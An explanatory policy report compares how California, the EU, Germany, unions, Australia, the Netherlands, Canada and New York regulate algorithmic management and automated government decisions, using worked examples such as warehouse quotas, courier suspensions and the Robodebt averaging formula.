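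The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". Suppose a program ranks fifty packers and the bottom five lose their jobs. If the program sends the dismissal letters itself, the employer has relied on it solely. If a manager glances at the list and signs, the employer has presumably relied on it primarily. If she weighs the ranking against attendance and what she has seen on the floor, the employer may have done neither, and then it doesn't have to corroborate the ranking or notify the packers. Employers therefore have a reason to describe every score as just one factor among several. The law partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

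Under the text, corroboration can come from independent evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses, or from the data that went into the software's output. A reviewer could therefore confirm that a packer is slow by reading the same scanner log that the program used. This would expose a mistake in the program's arithmetic but probably not a faulty scanner. The word "incomplete" may be more useful to workers, because a packing rate that doesn't account for an injury is arguably incomplete.

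An employer that relied primarily on a system to make a decision must say so in a separate, plain-language notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that a human corroborated the output, name a contact person and explain that the employee may ask for a description of her data. She has no right to appeal or to be heard, so if she learns that the software confused her with a colleague, she has to rely on the contact person's willingness to look into it.

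Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. If careful corroboration costs an employer $100 of a manager's time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above one in five. A lawsuit by the authorities can cost much more, because the law also allows punitive damages and legal fees. But according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, only the labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, so workers can't sue.

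### What California gave up to pass it

SB 947 is McNerney's second attempt. Newsom vetoed the first, the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), which would have required employers to notify workers before using an automated system for employment decisions. In his veto message, he called this overly burdensome, according to *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips. SB 947 requires notice only after a decision. When McNerney introduced it in February 2026, it also contained a new ban on systems that predict employees' future behaviour. The enacted version keeps only a narrow part of that ban, which forbids employers to predict that a worker will exercise her legal rights and act against her for it.

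The bill lost more on its way through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) records the successive versions.

| | Earlier versions | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the rights | Workers | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination |
| Data available on request | A copy of the last 12 months of data | A description of the data |
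| Who can sue | In some versions, the worker too | Public authorities only |

When a law drops the requirement to tell workers about a system before it is used, a packer may learn about the system only after it has counted against her, too late to change how she works or question the quota. A platform courier in the EU can do both from her first day.

Neither version of SB 947 covers some of the most intrusive kinds of monitoring. The bill forbids employers to infer protected characteristics such as religion, but it has no rule on inferring emotions. A separate California bill, AB 1883, addresses that practice and the collection of workers' neural data, such as readings from a headband that measures brain activity.

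### The courier in Milan and Los Angeles

Italy's new law should help the suspended courier if she works in Milan and the law follows the directive closely. A person would have to decide to suspend her. She should have written reasons by Friday evening, and "irregular activity" is too vague to count as one. She could ask for a review. If the company had mistaken her new phone for a second rider, it would have to restore her account or compensate her, and change the system if the system caused the mistake.

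She still loses the weekend's work. The directive gives her a chance to explain, which she didn't have before, but the company still sets the rules. If she did let her cousin use the account while she was in hospital, nothing in the directive obliges the company to be lenient.

If she lives in Berlin instead, she has much less protection. Germany hasn't passed its law yet, so for now she would have to rely on Article 22 and existing national law.

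SB 947 probably doesn't protect a courier in Los Angeles who works through an app, because the enacted law protects employees and Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, treats most such couriers as independent contractors. Lawmakers deleted the word "deactivation" almost everywhere in the bill but left it in the clause on the burden of proof. The courier's lawyer could argue that the legislature must therefore have meant to cover people like her, but one leftover word is a weak basis for a case. The rules of California's privacy regulator are more promising because they cover the suspension of independent contractors, though only where technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision.

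If a supermarket employed her to do the same job, SB 947 would apply. The supermarket couldn't suspend her using software alone. If it relied mainly on software, a manager would have to check the result, and the notice would include whom to call. She could complain to the labour commissioner, who can order temporary relief during an investigation. But she couldn't require anyone to listen to the story about the hospital.

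California therefore protects the supermarket driver better than the app courier, and the EU does the reverse.

### The AI Act and the jobs it leaves out

For conventional jobs in the EU, the main new law is the AI Act. It classifies as high-risk those AI systems that filter job applications, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate performance, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. Besides the oversight duty that starts in December 2027, employers will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before they introduce such a system. The Act doesn't require employers to ask workers first, and it gives workers no right to refuse.

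Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces or voices. A call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, but the ban doesn't cover software that marks their words as "negative" in a transcript. The Platform Work Directive is stricter because it forbids platforms to process any data on workers' emotional state, whatever the source.

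The Act doesn't cover software that only applies rules a person has written. Amazon's Baltimore system might not have counted as AI if it only compared packing rates with a quota, which takes simple subtraction. The table shows how three EU laws would treat some typical tools.

| Tool | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery app suspends a courier | Applies | High-risk if the software is AI | Applies if no human has a meaningful part |
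| An AI system recommends which packers to dismiss | Doesn't apply | High-risk | Applies only if managers follow it more or less automatically |
| A fixed formula raises every packer's quota each month | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| AI infers anger from a call-centre worker's voice | Doesn't apply | Banned | Applies only if a serious decision follows automatically |

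The biggest gap is the monthly quota, which may affect workers more than any other tool in the table and which none of the three laws clearly covers. National labour law and general health and safety rules still apply, and in some countries works councils can object, but how much this helps varies from place to place. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. It cites a study by Eurofound, an EU agency, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Firms may monitor jobs that were already stressful, so the study doesn't prove that monitoring is the cause, but it is a good reason to treat the pace of work as a health issue.

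### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that might fill this gap, and it opened a second round of consultation on the act in July 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, hoped the Commission would adopt the act, including a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. Adoption by the Commission would only make it a proposal, which Parliament and the member states could rewrite. Any draft leaked before then may differ from the proposal.

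Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to cover every sector and technology, whether or not the software is AI. Employers would have to assess risks to health, equality and autonomy before introducing a system and while using it, and suspend any system that proved harmful. They would also remain responsible for software bought from a vendor. Workers would have a right to independent human review. The Commission may not adopt these recommendations.

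For the monthly quota, a duty to assess health risks would probably protect workers better than a right to human review would. When the quota rises for everyone, a packer has no individual decision to contest, but an assessor could compare how many people get hurt at 110 parcels an hour with how many get hurt at 100.

### Are the rules too broad or too expensive?

The employers' federation BusinessEurope argued in its *Algorithmic management policy orientation note* (2023) that the risks of algorithmic management depend very much on how it is used, and that the practice was still in its early stages. The OECD's figures have weakened the claim about early stages, at least for simple tools. The point about use is a serious objection to any law that treats a shift-scheduling program like a system that dismisses people. Lawyers for Californian employers make a similar complaint about SB 947.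 CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) calls SB 947's definition of an automated system very broad, and notes that the duties it imposes come on top of the state's existing anti-discrimination rules for such tools.

A broad definition matters less if few uses trigger the expensive duties. Under SB 947, an employer can keep using its scheduling software as before, because the duties to corroborate and notify arise only when the employer disciplines or dismisses someone. The broad definition mattered more under SB 7, which required notice whether or not the system ever harmed anyone.

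Corroboration also seems to require little staff time for a large employer. A warehouse like Amazon's in Baltimore, with 2,500 workers, might dismiss 300 a year. If a manager spends two hours on each dismissal and twenty minutes checking each of 3,000 warnings, the total is 1,600 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. The times and the number of warnings are invented. A small firm that bought the software because it had no personnel department would find the work harder to absorb, though it would also have far fewer dismissals to check.

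Employers have a better argument about the quality of decisions. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used these tools thought their own decisions had improved, and software may treat workers more consistently than a supervisor who has favourites. Requiring a human to take part in every decision could bring that favouritism back. But nearly two-thirds of these managers also had at least one concern about the tools' effect on workers. The most common, which 28% raised, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Naming a responsible person, as the directive and SB 947 both require in some form, addresses that concern while keeping the software's consistency.

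Platforms worry that regulation would make the work less flexible. MindLounge cites a survey by the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com in which eight in ten of its couriers in the UK and Ireland gave flexibility as their main reason for choosing the job. Even if the company's survey is right, this concern applies mainly to Article 5, because employee status could bring fixed shifts. It is a poor reason to oppose explaining suspensions, since a courier whose account is closed has no flexibility.

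Firms that operate in several countries also complain that each country is implementing the directive differently and at a different time. This is expensive, and governments that are late are partly to blame. A common EU standard and settling disputes about a system before it goes live would both help. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* tests, with workers in three German manufacturing firms, whether consulting workers can benefit both them and their employers.

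## Should workers have a say over the system itself?

The packer whose quota rises every month has no mistake to appeal against, because her problem began when somebody chose what to measure, how much to expect and when to send a warning.

### An accurate score and an unreasonable quota

Suppose ten packers work at these average speeds, in parcels per hour: 94, 98, 101, 103, 104, 106, 107, 109, 112 and 118. With a quota of 100, two get a warning. If the company raises the quota to 110, eight do. A reviewer who checks all eight against the scanner log will confirm every warning, because each packer was below 110. She could let one packer off, but letting off all six who met the old quota would amount to restoring it, which she has no authority to do.

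The threshold for a warning matters too. If the company warned only packers who fell more than 5% short of the new quota, the line would be 104.5 and five people would get a warning instead of eight. The choice of metric also matters. The packer at 101 may be handling boxes of books while the fastest one packs socks, and if the company counted kilos, their ranking might reverse. None of these choices is a mistake, so a procedure for finding mistakes won't change them.

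Aloisi and De Stefano describe a similar problem with AI tools. Employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes staff faster, even when staff spend much of their time checking and correcting what it produces.

### What workers can block

A quota applies to everyone, so workers usually have to challenge it as a group. Laws and contracts give groups several kinds of influence, which differ mainly in what happens if the employer disagrees.

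| Form | What the employer must do | What workers can block or change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers about the system | Nothing directly, though they can use what they learn in a complaint or a campaign |
| Consultation | Hear workers' views before deciding | They may persuade the employer, but it can go ahead without their agreement |
| Co-determination | Reach an agreement with their representatives, or let a neutral body decide | They can hold up the system until then, but the neutral body may side with the employer |
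| Collective bargaining | Negotiate with a union and keep to any contract they sign | Anything the employer will concede, which depends on the union's strength and often on its ability to strike |

The AI Act's duty to workers regarding high-risk systems is only to inform them, while the Platform Work Directive also requires consultation. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey reported consulting workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. This consultation could range from months of discussion to one meeting the week before launch, and the OECD notes that researchers still need to study how well such measures work.

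### German works councils

German works councils have rights to information, consultation or co-determination, depending on the subject. An employer that plans to use AI in its working procedures must tell the council in good time and discuss the effects on staff. If a system can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, the employer also needs the council's agreement to introduce and use it. *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a CHRO Association guide for heads of personnel, calls this "a veto".

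If the works council and the employer can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has an equal number of members from each side and an independent chair who votes only to break a tie. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, so "veto" slightly overstates the works council's power, since it can't be sure of keeping a scanner system out for good. But the employer can't simply install the system on its own terms, and it has a reason to offer concessions rather than risk the committee's decision.

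The council can also call in outside experts at the employer's expense. Normally it has to show that it needs an expert, but the law assumes this need when the council has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details.

In Germany, a works council's right to co-determination depends on whether a tool monitors workers, not on whether it uses AI. *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes a case in which a court rejected a works council's claim because the AI tool did not itself monitor anyone. The court also rejected health as a ground for co-determination because there was no proof that using AI at work endangers health. A works council may therefore have only information and consultation rights over a chatbot that changes everybody's job, even though it has full co-determination rights over a simple scanner that monitors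 workers.

The law requires the council's agreement on performance-related bonus rates and on general criteria for assessing staff, but it doesn't mention the pace of work. A council can still use its power over the scanner to bargain about the quota. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski et al., 2024) describes a logistics company where this seems to have happened. Agreements with the works council there prevented management from using new software to raise performance targets or cut jobs. A similar agreement would have spared six of the ten packers a warning. If the suspended courier were an employee, her works council could refuse fraud-detection software unless the company agreed to hear couriers before suspending them and to make allowances for hospital stays.

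Other agreements limit what managers can see. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Deutsche Telekom that lets managers see performance figures only for groups of at least five employees. Employees can see their own figures and choose to share them, but team leaders are not allowed to ask for them. Without this ban, managers could get around the group rule. If five call-centre workers average 9.2 calls an hour, they handle 46 between them, so a manager who learned that four of them handle ten each could work out that the fifth handles six.

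IBM Germany's 2020 agreement sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans automated decisions about staff without human oversight, permits training recommendations that only the employee and her supervisor can see, and requires closer scrutiny of uses in between, such as career planning. An agreement made the same year at Amazon's Alexa business in Germany bars the company from using algorithm-generated performance data to promote or dismiss workers, which is nearly the opposite of the system Amazon's lawyer described in Baltimore.

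These are some of the best examples rather than typical ones. Works councillors at Deutsche Telekom and IBM told the researchers that their agreements had improved health and safety, but they were judging agreements that works councils had negotiated. Such agreements seem to be spreading. In surveys of German companies described in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, four reported a specialised AI agreement in 2024 and 31 did in 2025.

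### The Hollywood writers' contract

Unions can bargain over subjects that no statute lists. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for almost five months. AI was one of the issues, according to the Guild's magazine, Written By.

The contract that ended the strike restricts the use of AI without banning it. AI-generated text doesn't count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material the studio gives them was made with it. The Guild also kept the ability to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, as the law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted.

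Without these rules, a studio could have had a chatbot write a first draft and then hired a writer to revise it at the lower rate for rewrites. If she had complained, a review would have found that the studio had paid her the correct rate for a rewrite.

The successor contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it preserves the 2023 protections and adds a duty to notify the Guild when a studio licenses writers' work to train AI. The WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026) limits this duty to paid licences to unaffiliated companies for commercial systems that are open to the public and produce new material. A studio that trained its own system on the scripts wouldn't have to give notice. The Guild can ask for a meeting about a licence, including about payment for writers, but the clause gives it no power to block one. Although the union had gone on strike partly over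 AI, its rights over this licensing are weaker than those a German works council has over a scanner.

### An experiment with consultation

Employers may accept limits like these more readily if they don't lose productivity. In a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms, Milanez explored whether consultation could achieve this. The experiment altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected productivity, representing the firm's interests, and job quality, representing the workers'. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality.

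For example, a system might set packers a target for the whole shift instead of for each hour. They could then slow down when tired and catch up later, and the firm might ship just as many parcels.

The result is encouraging, but it relies on the participants' judgment that the agreed design would preserve productivity, which is weaker evidence than months of output from a working factory. Milanez calls for research with more participants, sectors and countries. The German setting may also have helped, because managers there know that a works council can delay a real monitoring system. Employers who are free to ignore what workers say might not listen as carefully.

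Other evidence is scarce. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project on German works councils, calls the role of worker voice in how firms adopt AI "largely unstudied".

### The case for bargaining over design

Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to bargain over whether an employer introduces a system and how it works. They argue that algorithms extend managers' power well beyond what traditional supervision allowed. Data protection law can't correct this by itself, because lawmakers didn't design it to give workers collective oversight of technology. Employers often consult workers too late, shortly before installation, when they have no real influence over the system. Bargaining therefore has to start while the employer is still choosing a system. This bargaining would add to the legal minimum that Aloisi and De Stefano want from the Quality Jobs Act.

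They also argue that participation improves innovation, citing the OECD experiment, but this part of their case is weaker. They write that consultation preserved productivity gains, whereas Milanez reports that the participants believed it would. They also consider consultation insufficient, but that is what the experiment tested, so it can't show that bargaining works better.

Their point about timing doesn't depend on the experiment and is more convincing. A quota is easy to change while it is still a proposal, but much harder to change once the company has relied on it to promise customers next-day delivery.

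*Participatory AI* (2025) reports that Scandinavian unions negotiated over workplace computer systems in the 1970s, but that system design is largely absent from collective agreements today. To bargain over these systems, workers would need information about them. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* proposes that companies keep a public register of every algorithm they use to manage workers, including how much each input counts. It also proposes that collective agreements, where they exist, give workers meaningful information about how the company develops and uses its algorithms, in confidence if necessary.

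### Delay, coverage, expertise and insiders

A company that spends nine months negotiating an agreement about one product may find that the vendor has already replaced the product. German works agreements can also become outdated, because on matters subject to co-determination they remain in force after they expire until a new agreement replaces them. The CHRO Association warns that a bad agreement can lock a company into terms that are hard to uphold.

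But the association's remedy is to write agreements for categories of AI use instead of named products, and to involve works councils early. It reports higher acceptance and smoother workflows where councils help introduce AI. IBM's risk classes also save time, since low-risk tools don't need a new negotiation. Some delay is probably justified for a system that can put people out of work.

A more serious problem is that many workers have no union or works council. TechEquity's *Take the mic* (2025) describes unions as the most effective way for workers to influence technology, but notes that only a minority of US workers belong to one. German works councils exist only where employees have elected them. Aloisi and De Stefano's answer is the legal minimum, which would protect everyone and which unions could improve on. This helps only in part, because a packer in a warehouse without a union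 might get an assessment of whether the quota is dangerous but would have nobody to bargain for a lower one.

Even where workers have representatives, those representatives may not understand the software. Doellgast and colleagues cite research on a mechanical engineering company and a large food-delivery company, where works councils had trouble understanding, monitoring and shaping algorithmic systems. At the logistics company, the council had won limits on targets, but workers had no ongoing role in implementing the system, because management knew so much more about it.

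Worker representatives can get help from outside experts and from other representatives. Koehne et al. (2023) found that representatives cope by networking with other works councils and by using checklists and pilot projects. Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements* points to a database of existing AI clauses that unions can learn from.

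Some rules also take little technical knowledge to enforce. A limit of 100 parcels an hour works whatever software counts them. A ban on biased task allocation is harder, because someone has to analyse the data to find out whether the company has broken it.

Finally, representatives may protect the people who elect them at the expense of others. In February 2025 American dockworkers won a 62% pay rise over six years, kept a ban on fully automated machines, and gained a guarantee of at least one worker for each additional autonomous crane. Importers and their customers, who had no vote on the contract, may bear part of the cost. A works council could accept harsh monitoring of agency staff in return for milder monitoring of permanent employees.

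Some unions do support workers they don't represent. In December 2023, KB Bank in South Korea announced it would end its contracts with two call-centre contractors, and 240 people would have lost their jobs. The call-centre workers' union blamed AI chatbots, which had reduced the number of calls. The union for the bank's own staff condemned the plan, and the bank dropped it after protests and political pressure. Doellgast and colleagues find that negotiations over AI work better where unions show this kind of solidarity, but such solidarity isn't guaranteed. Job applicants and agency workers therefore still need rights that don't depend on someone else's union, such as protection against discrimination.

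## How can citizens keep control when governments automate decisions?

People who claim benefits depend on the law that binds the benefits agency, and on the officials, courts and legislators who are supposed to apply it, because no works council can delay the agency's software on their behalf. Australia and the Netherlands had all of these safeguards, but for years they failed to stop the authorities from demanding large sums from people who had done little or nothing wrong.

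### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government ran a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. The Department of Human Services divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight, even though Australian benefits depend on what someone actually earns in each fortnight.

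In this invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 that the claimant earns in that fortnight. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly collects A$6,500. She then finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and has earned A$26,000 by the end of the year. The software averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. With that income she should have received only A$75 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights and that she owes A$5,525, when she owes nothing.

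Income averaging works for people with steady earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the official inquiry, points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

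Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate, and they could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were five years old, and the department used their average income if they didn't answer. The number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

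Some people couldn't answer because of disability or distress. Markers on the department's files should have kept vulnerable people out of the scheme or got them extra help, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that these markers often lapsed. People who challenged a debt could win, and tribunal members ruled against averaging in many cases. But the department neither appealed these decisions nor changed its method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants had little chance of hearing about them.

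In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers also advised officials that averaging didn't fit the existing legislation, but the proposal that reached the Cabinet the next year left out this advice. The government then counted the expected savings in its May 2015 budget.

An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. It stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description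 of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The software played a fairly small part in this. It divided by 26 correctly, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same kind of false debts, though far fewer of them. The clerk might also have asked why someone with a full-time salary was supposedly receiving unemployment benefit at the same time. People decided to use averages and to put the burden of proof on claimants, and they kept to that decision after tribunals had told them it was unlawful.

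### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate, and settles the difference later. For more than a decade, it wrongly treated parents as fraudsters or made them repay the full benefit because of minor mistakes, and some lost their homes. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

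From 2013, a risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had based its scores partly on whether applicants were Dutch citizens, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office had also kept unnecessary records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who received a high-scoring file didn't learn why the model had picked it.

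The repayment demands followed from the law and the tax office's interpretation of it. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove that she paid only €1,700 of her €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would reduce her benefit by 2.5%, or €250. Under the "all-or-nothing" rule, she had to repay the full €10,000. The tax office also refused payment plans to parents it accused, often on weak evidence, of intent or gross negligence.

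Parents often couldn't find out which document was missing, so they couldn't supply it. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families whose benefits the tax office had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency. That year Sandra Palmen, an adviser inside the tax office, wrote that it had acted unlawfully towards these families, but managers set her advice aside. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed for proportionality.

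The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Removing the risk model would have spared many foreign parents checks they should never have faced. But investigators had picked the 232 families without it, and anyone they caught with a missing receipt would still have had to repay everything. Under a proportionate rule, the mother in our example would have had to repay €250, even with the same biased model in use.

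### What the legal tools can do

The same safeguards wouldn't have helped Australian claimants and Dutch parents equally. The law supported the Australian claimants, but the agency ignored it, whereas in the Netherlands even the courts interpreted the law against the parents.

One safeguard is to require a law that authorises automation. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, allows national laws to make exceptions to its ban on solely automated decisions. This requirement would have done little to prevent Australia's Robodebt scheme. Australian law already allowed the department to let computer programs make social security decisions, but no law allowed it to infer a fortnight's income from a year's. The legislature therefore has to authorise the rule that the software applies, as well as the use of software. Even that wouldn't have been enough in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because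 the harsh rule appeared to have parliament's authority.

A duty to give reasons would have helped in both countries. If the department's letter had listed thirteen fortnights at A$1,000 each, the woman in the example would have seen the mistake at once. A Dutch mother needed to be told which €300 was in dispute.

In Australia, appeals corrected individual debts but didn't change the method used to calculate them. If an agency keeps losing on the same point, a legislature could require it either to stop the practice or to appeal to a court whose ruling will bind it. The legislature could also make tribunals publish such decisions. Only a different reading of the law or a hardship clause would have helped parents who lost under the all-or-nothing rule.

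An impact assessment can catch errors before anyone has a debt to appeal. Testing Robodebt's averaging formula on a few hundred old cases with known fortnightly earnings would have exposed the problem in a week or so. Journalists, lawyers and legislators can then use a public register to find out which systems exist. The Netherlands opened one after its childcare benefits scandal, but an entry that said only "income matching" would have alerted few people to the problem with Robodebt.

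Finally, the law can reserve some decisions for people. Germany's administrative procedure act permits a fully automated decision only if another law authorises it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. This stops software from deciding alone, for example, whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. This rule doesn't help if the law gives officials no discretion, and Dutch officials believed they had none.

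### Canada's directive and its four levels

Canada has combined most of these tools in one policy since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers simple rules as well as AI, and applies even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive would therefore have covered a scheme like Robodebt. Departments must consult their lawyers from the start, test the system and its data, and publish an impact assessment before launch.

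The assessment is a questionnaire. The May 2026 version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The percentage of those points that a system scores determines its level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software |
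| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A human |

The last column follows the directive as it stood before June 2025. Amendments that month strengthened testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The amount of human involvement still depends on the level, and higher levels also bring stricter peer review. Under the earlier text, Level III systems needed approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV systems from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

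A human has to make the final decision only from Level III upwards, so the risk score determines whether the software may decide alone. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, such as consulting people and keeping audit trails, has its risk score lowered by 15%. A system with 96 risk points, or 57% of the maximum, requires a human to make the final decision. With the reduction, its score falls to 81.6 points, or 48%, and the software may decide alone. The precautions may well make mistakes rarer, but they don't make a mistake any less harmful to the person it affects.

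The questions about effects on people are worth 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for data. A system that scored the maximum for its effects and type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, which is only Level II. A real benefits system would score higher because it uses personal data. Still, a crude formula such as averaging earns few points for complexity, however much damage it can do. Under the tool's instructions, departments that don't know the right answer must also choose the lowest-scoring one, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes a system look safer. It would be more cautious to assume the worst until someone finds out.

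The directive is an internal government policy, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that ignores it. It requires departments to tell people about their existing rights of appeal, but creates no new ones. Canada has also published an early version of a public AI register, which officials assembled from impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and similar records.

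### New York's LOADinG Act

New York State put similar duties into law and later removed them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act in December 2024. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, the original law required meaningful human review of certain automated decisions by state agencies, required impact assessments, and protected the agencies' employees.

In February 2025, ten months before the main duties were due to start, the legislature repealed the first two. An expansion signed that December restored the impact assessments and some human review, but another amendment repealed them in February 2026. Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, which traces these changes, finds that neither version of the duties ever bound an agency. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated the repeals in private, so their reasons aren't on record.

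The job protections remain and now cover counties, cities, villages and school districts as well as state agencies. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), public employers may not use AI systems in ways that displace employees or transfer their existing duties to those systems. The protections expire in July 2028. Agencies must also disclose the automated tools they use for decisions about their own staff.

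The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, objects that the ban on transferring duties applies even if nobody loses a job or any pay, and so rules out the most valuable uses of AI. That criticism of the wording is fair, although the institute has found no reported disputes under the law so far. The ban doesn't require a caseworker to look at a claimant's file, though one could defend it as a way to keep experienced caseworkers who might notice the next Robodebt. The state's definition of AI also excludes basic calculations and rule-based systems, so it wouldn't cover an averaging formula. A New Yorker who loses her welfare payments still has the constitutional right to a hearing that the Supreme Court recognised in 1970, but the LOADinG Act now adds almost nothing to that right.

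### Courts and legislatures

A judge who uses AI can weaken the appeal process on which other safeguards depend. In January 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, asked ChatGPT about a case over an autistic child's medical fees and included its answers in the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court decided in 2024 that judges may use such tools for support if they disclose it and check the results, but the tools may not replace the judges' own reasoning. Two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to draft them.

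Errors of that kind are easy to spot when a ruling cites a case that doesn't exist. It is harder to tell whether the written reasons are the judge's own. An appeal court reviews those reasons, and if a model wrote them after the judge had glanced at its suggested outcome, the court is reviewing an argument that nobody relied on. The EU's AI Act treats systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, so its oversight duties for listed uses will cover them from December 2027.

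Legislators have used AI too. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and review its laws. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include drafting laws. This omission seems defensible, because civil servants and lobbyists have always drafted bills for elected members, and voters keep their influence as long as those members understand what they vote on. But if AI leads to more and longer bills, members may understand less of what they vote on.

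### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Tirana Times (2025) reported that Diella was to oversee public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella.

On 8 October 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a request from 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that the provisions had no independent legal effect for it to review. It also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. The headline of 24 ore's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) summarizes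 the full decision as holding that Diella is an AI platform, not an official.

A company that loses a tender can therefore presumably still hold the contracting authority responsible, whatever part Diella played. But the ruling leaves the government free to call software a minister. If the system began to influence who wins contracts, someone would have to challenge a specific award, and would first have to find out how the system had affected it.

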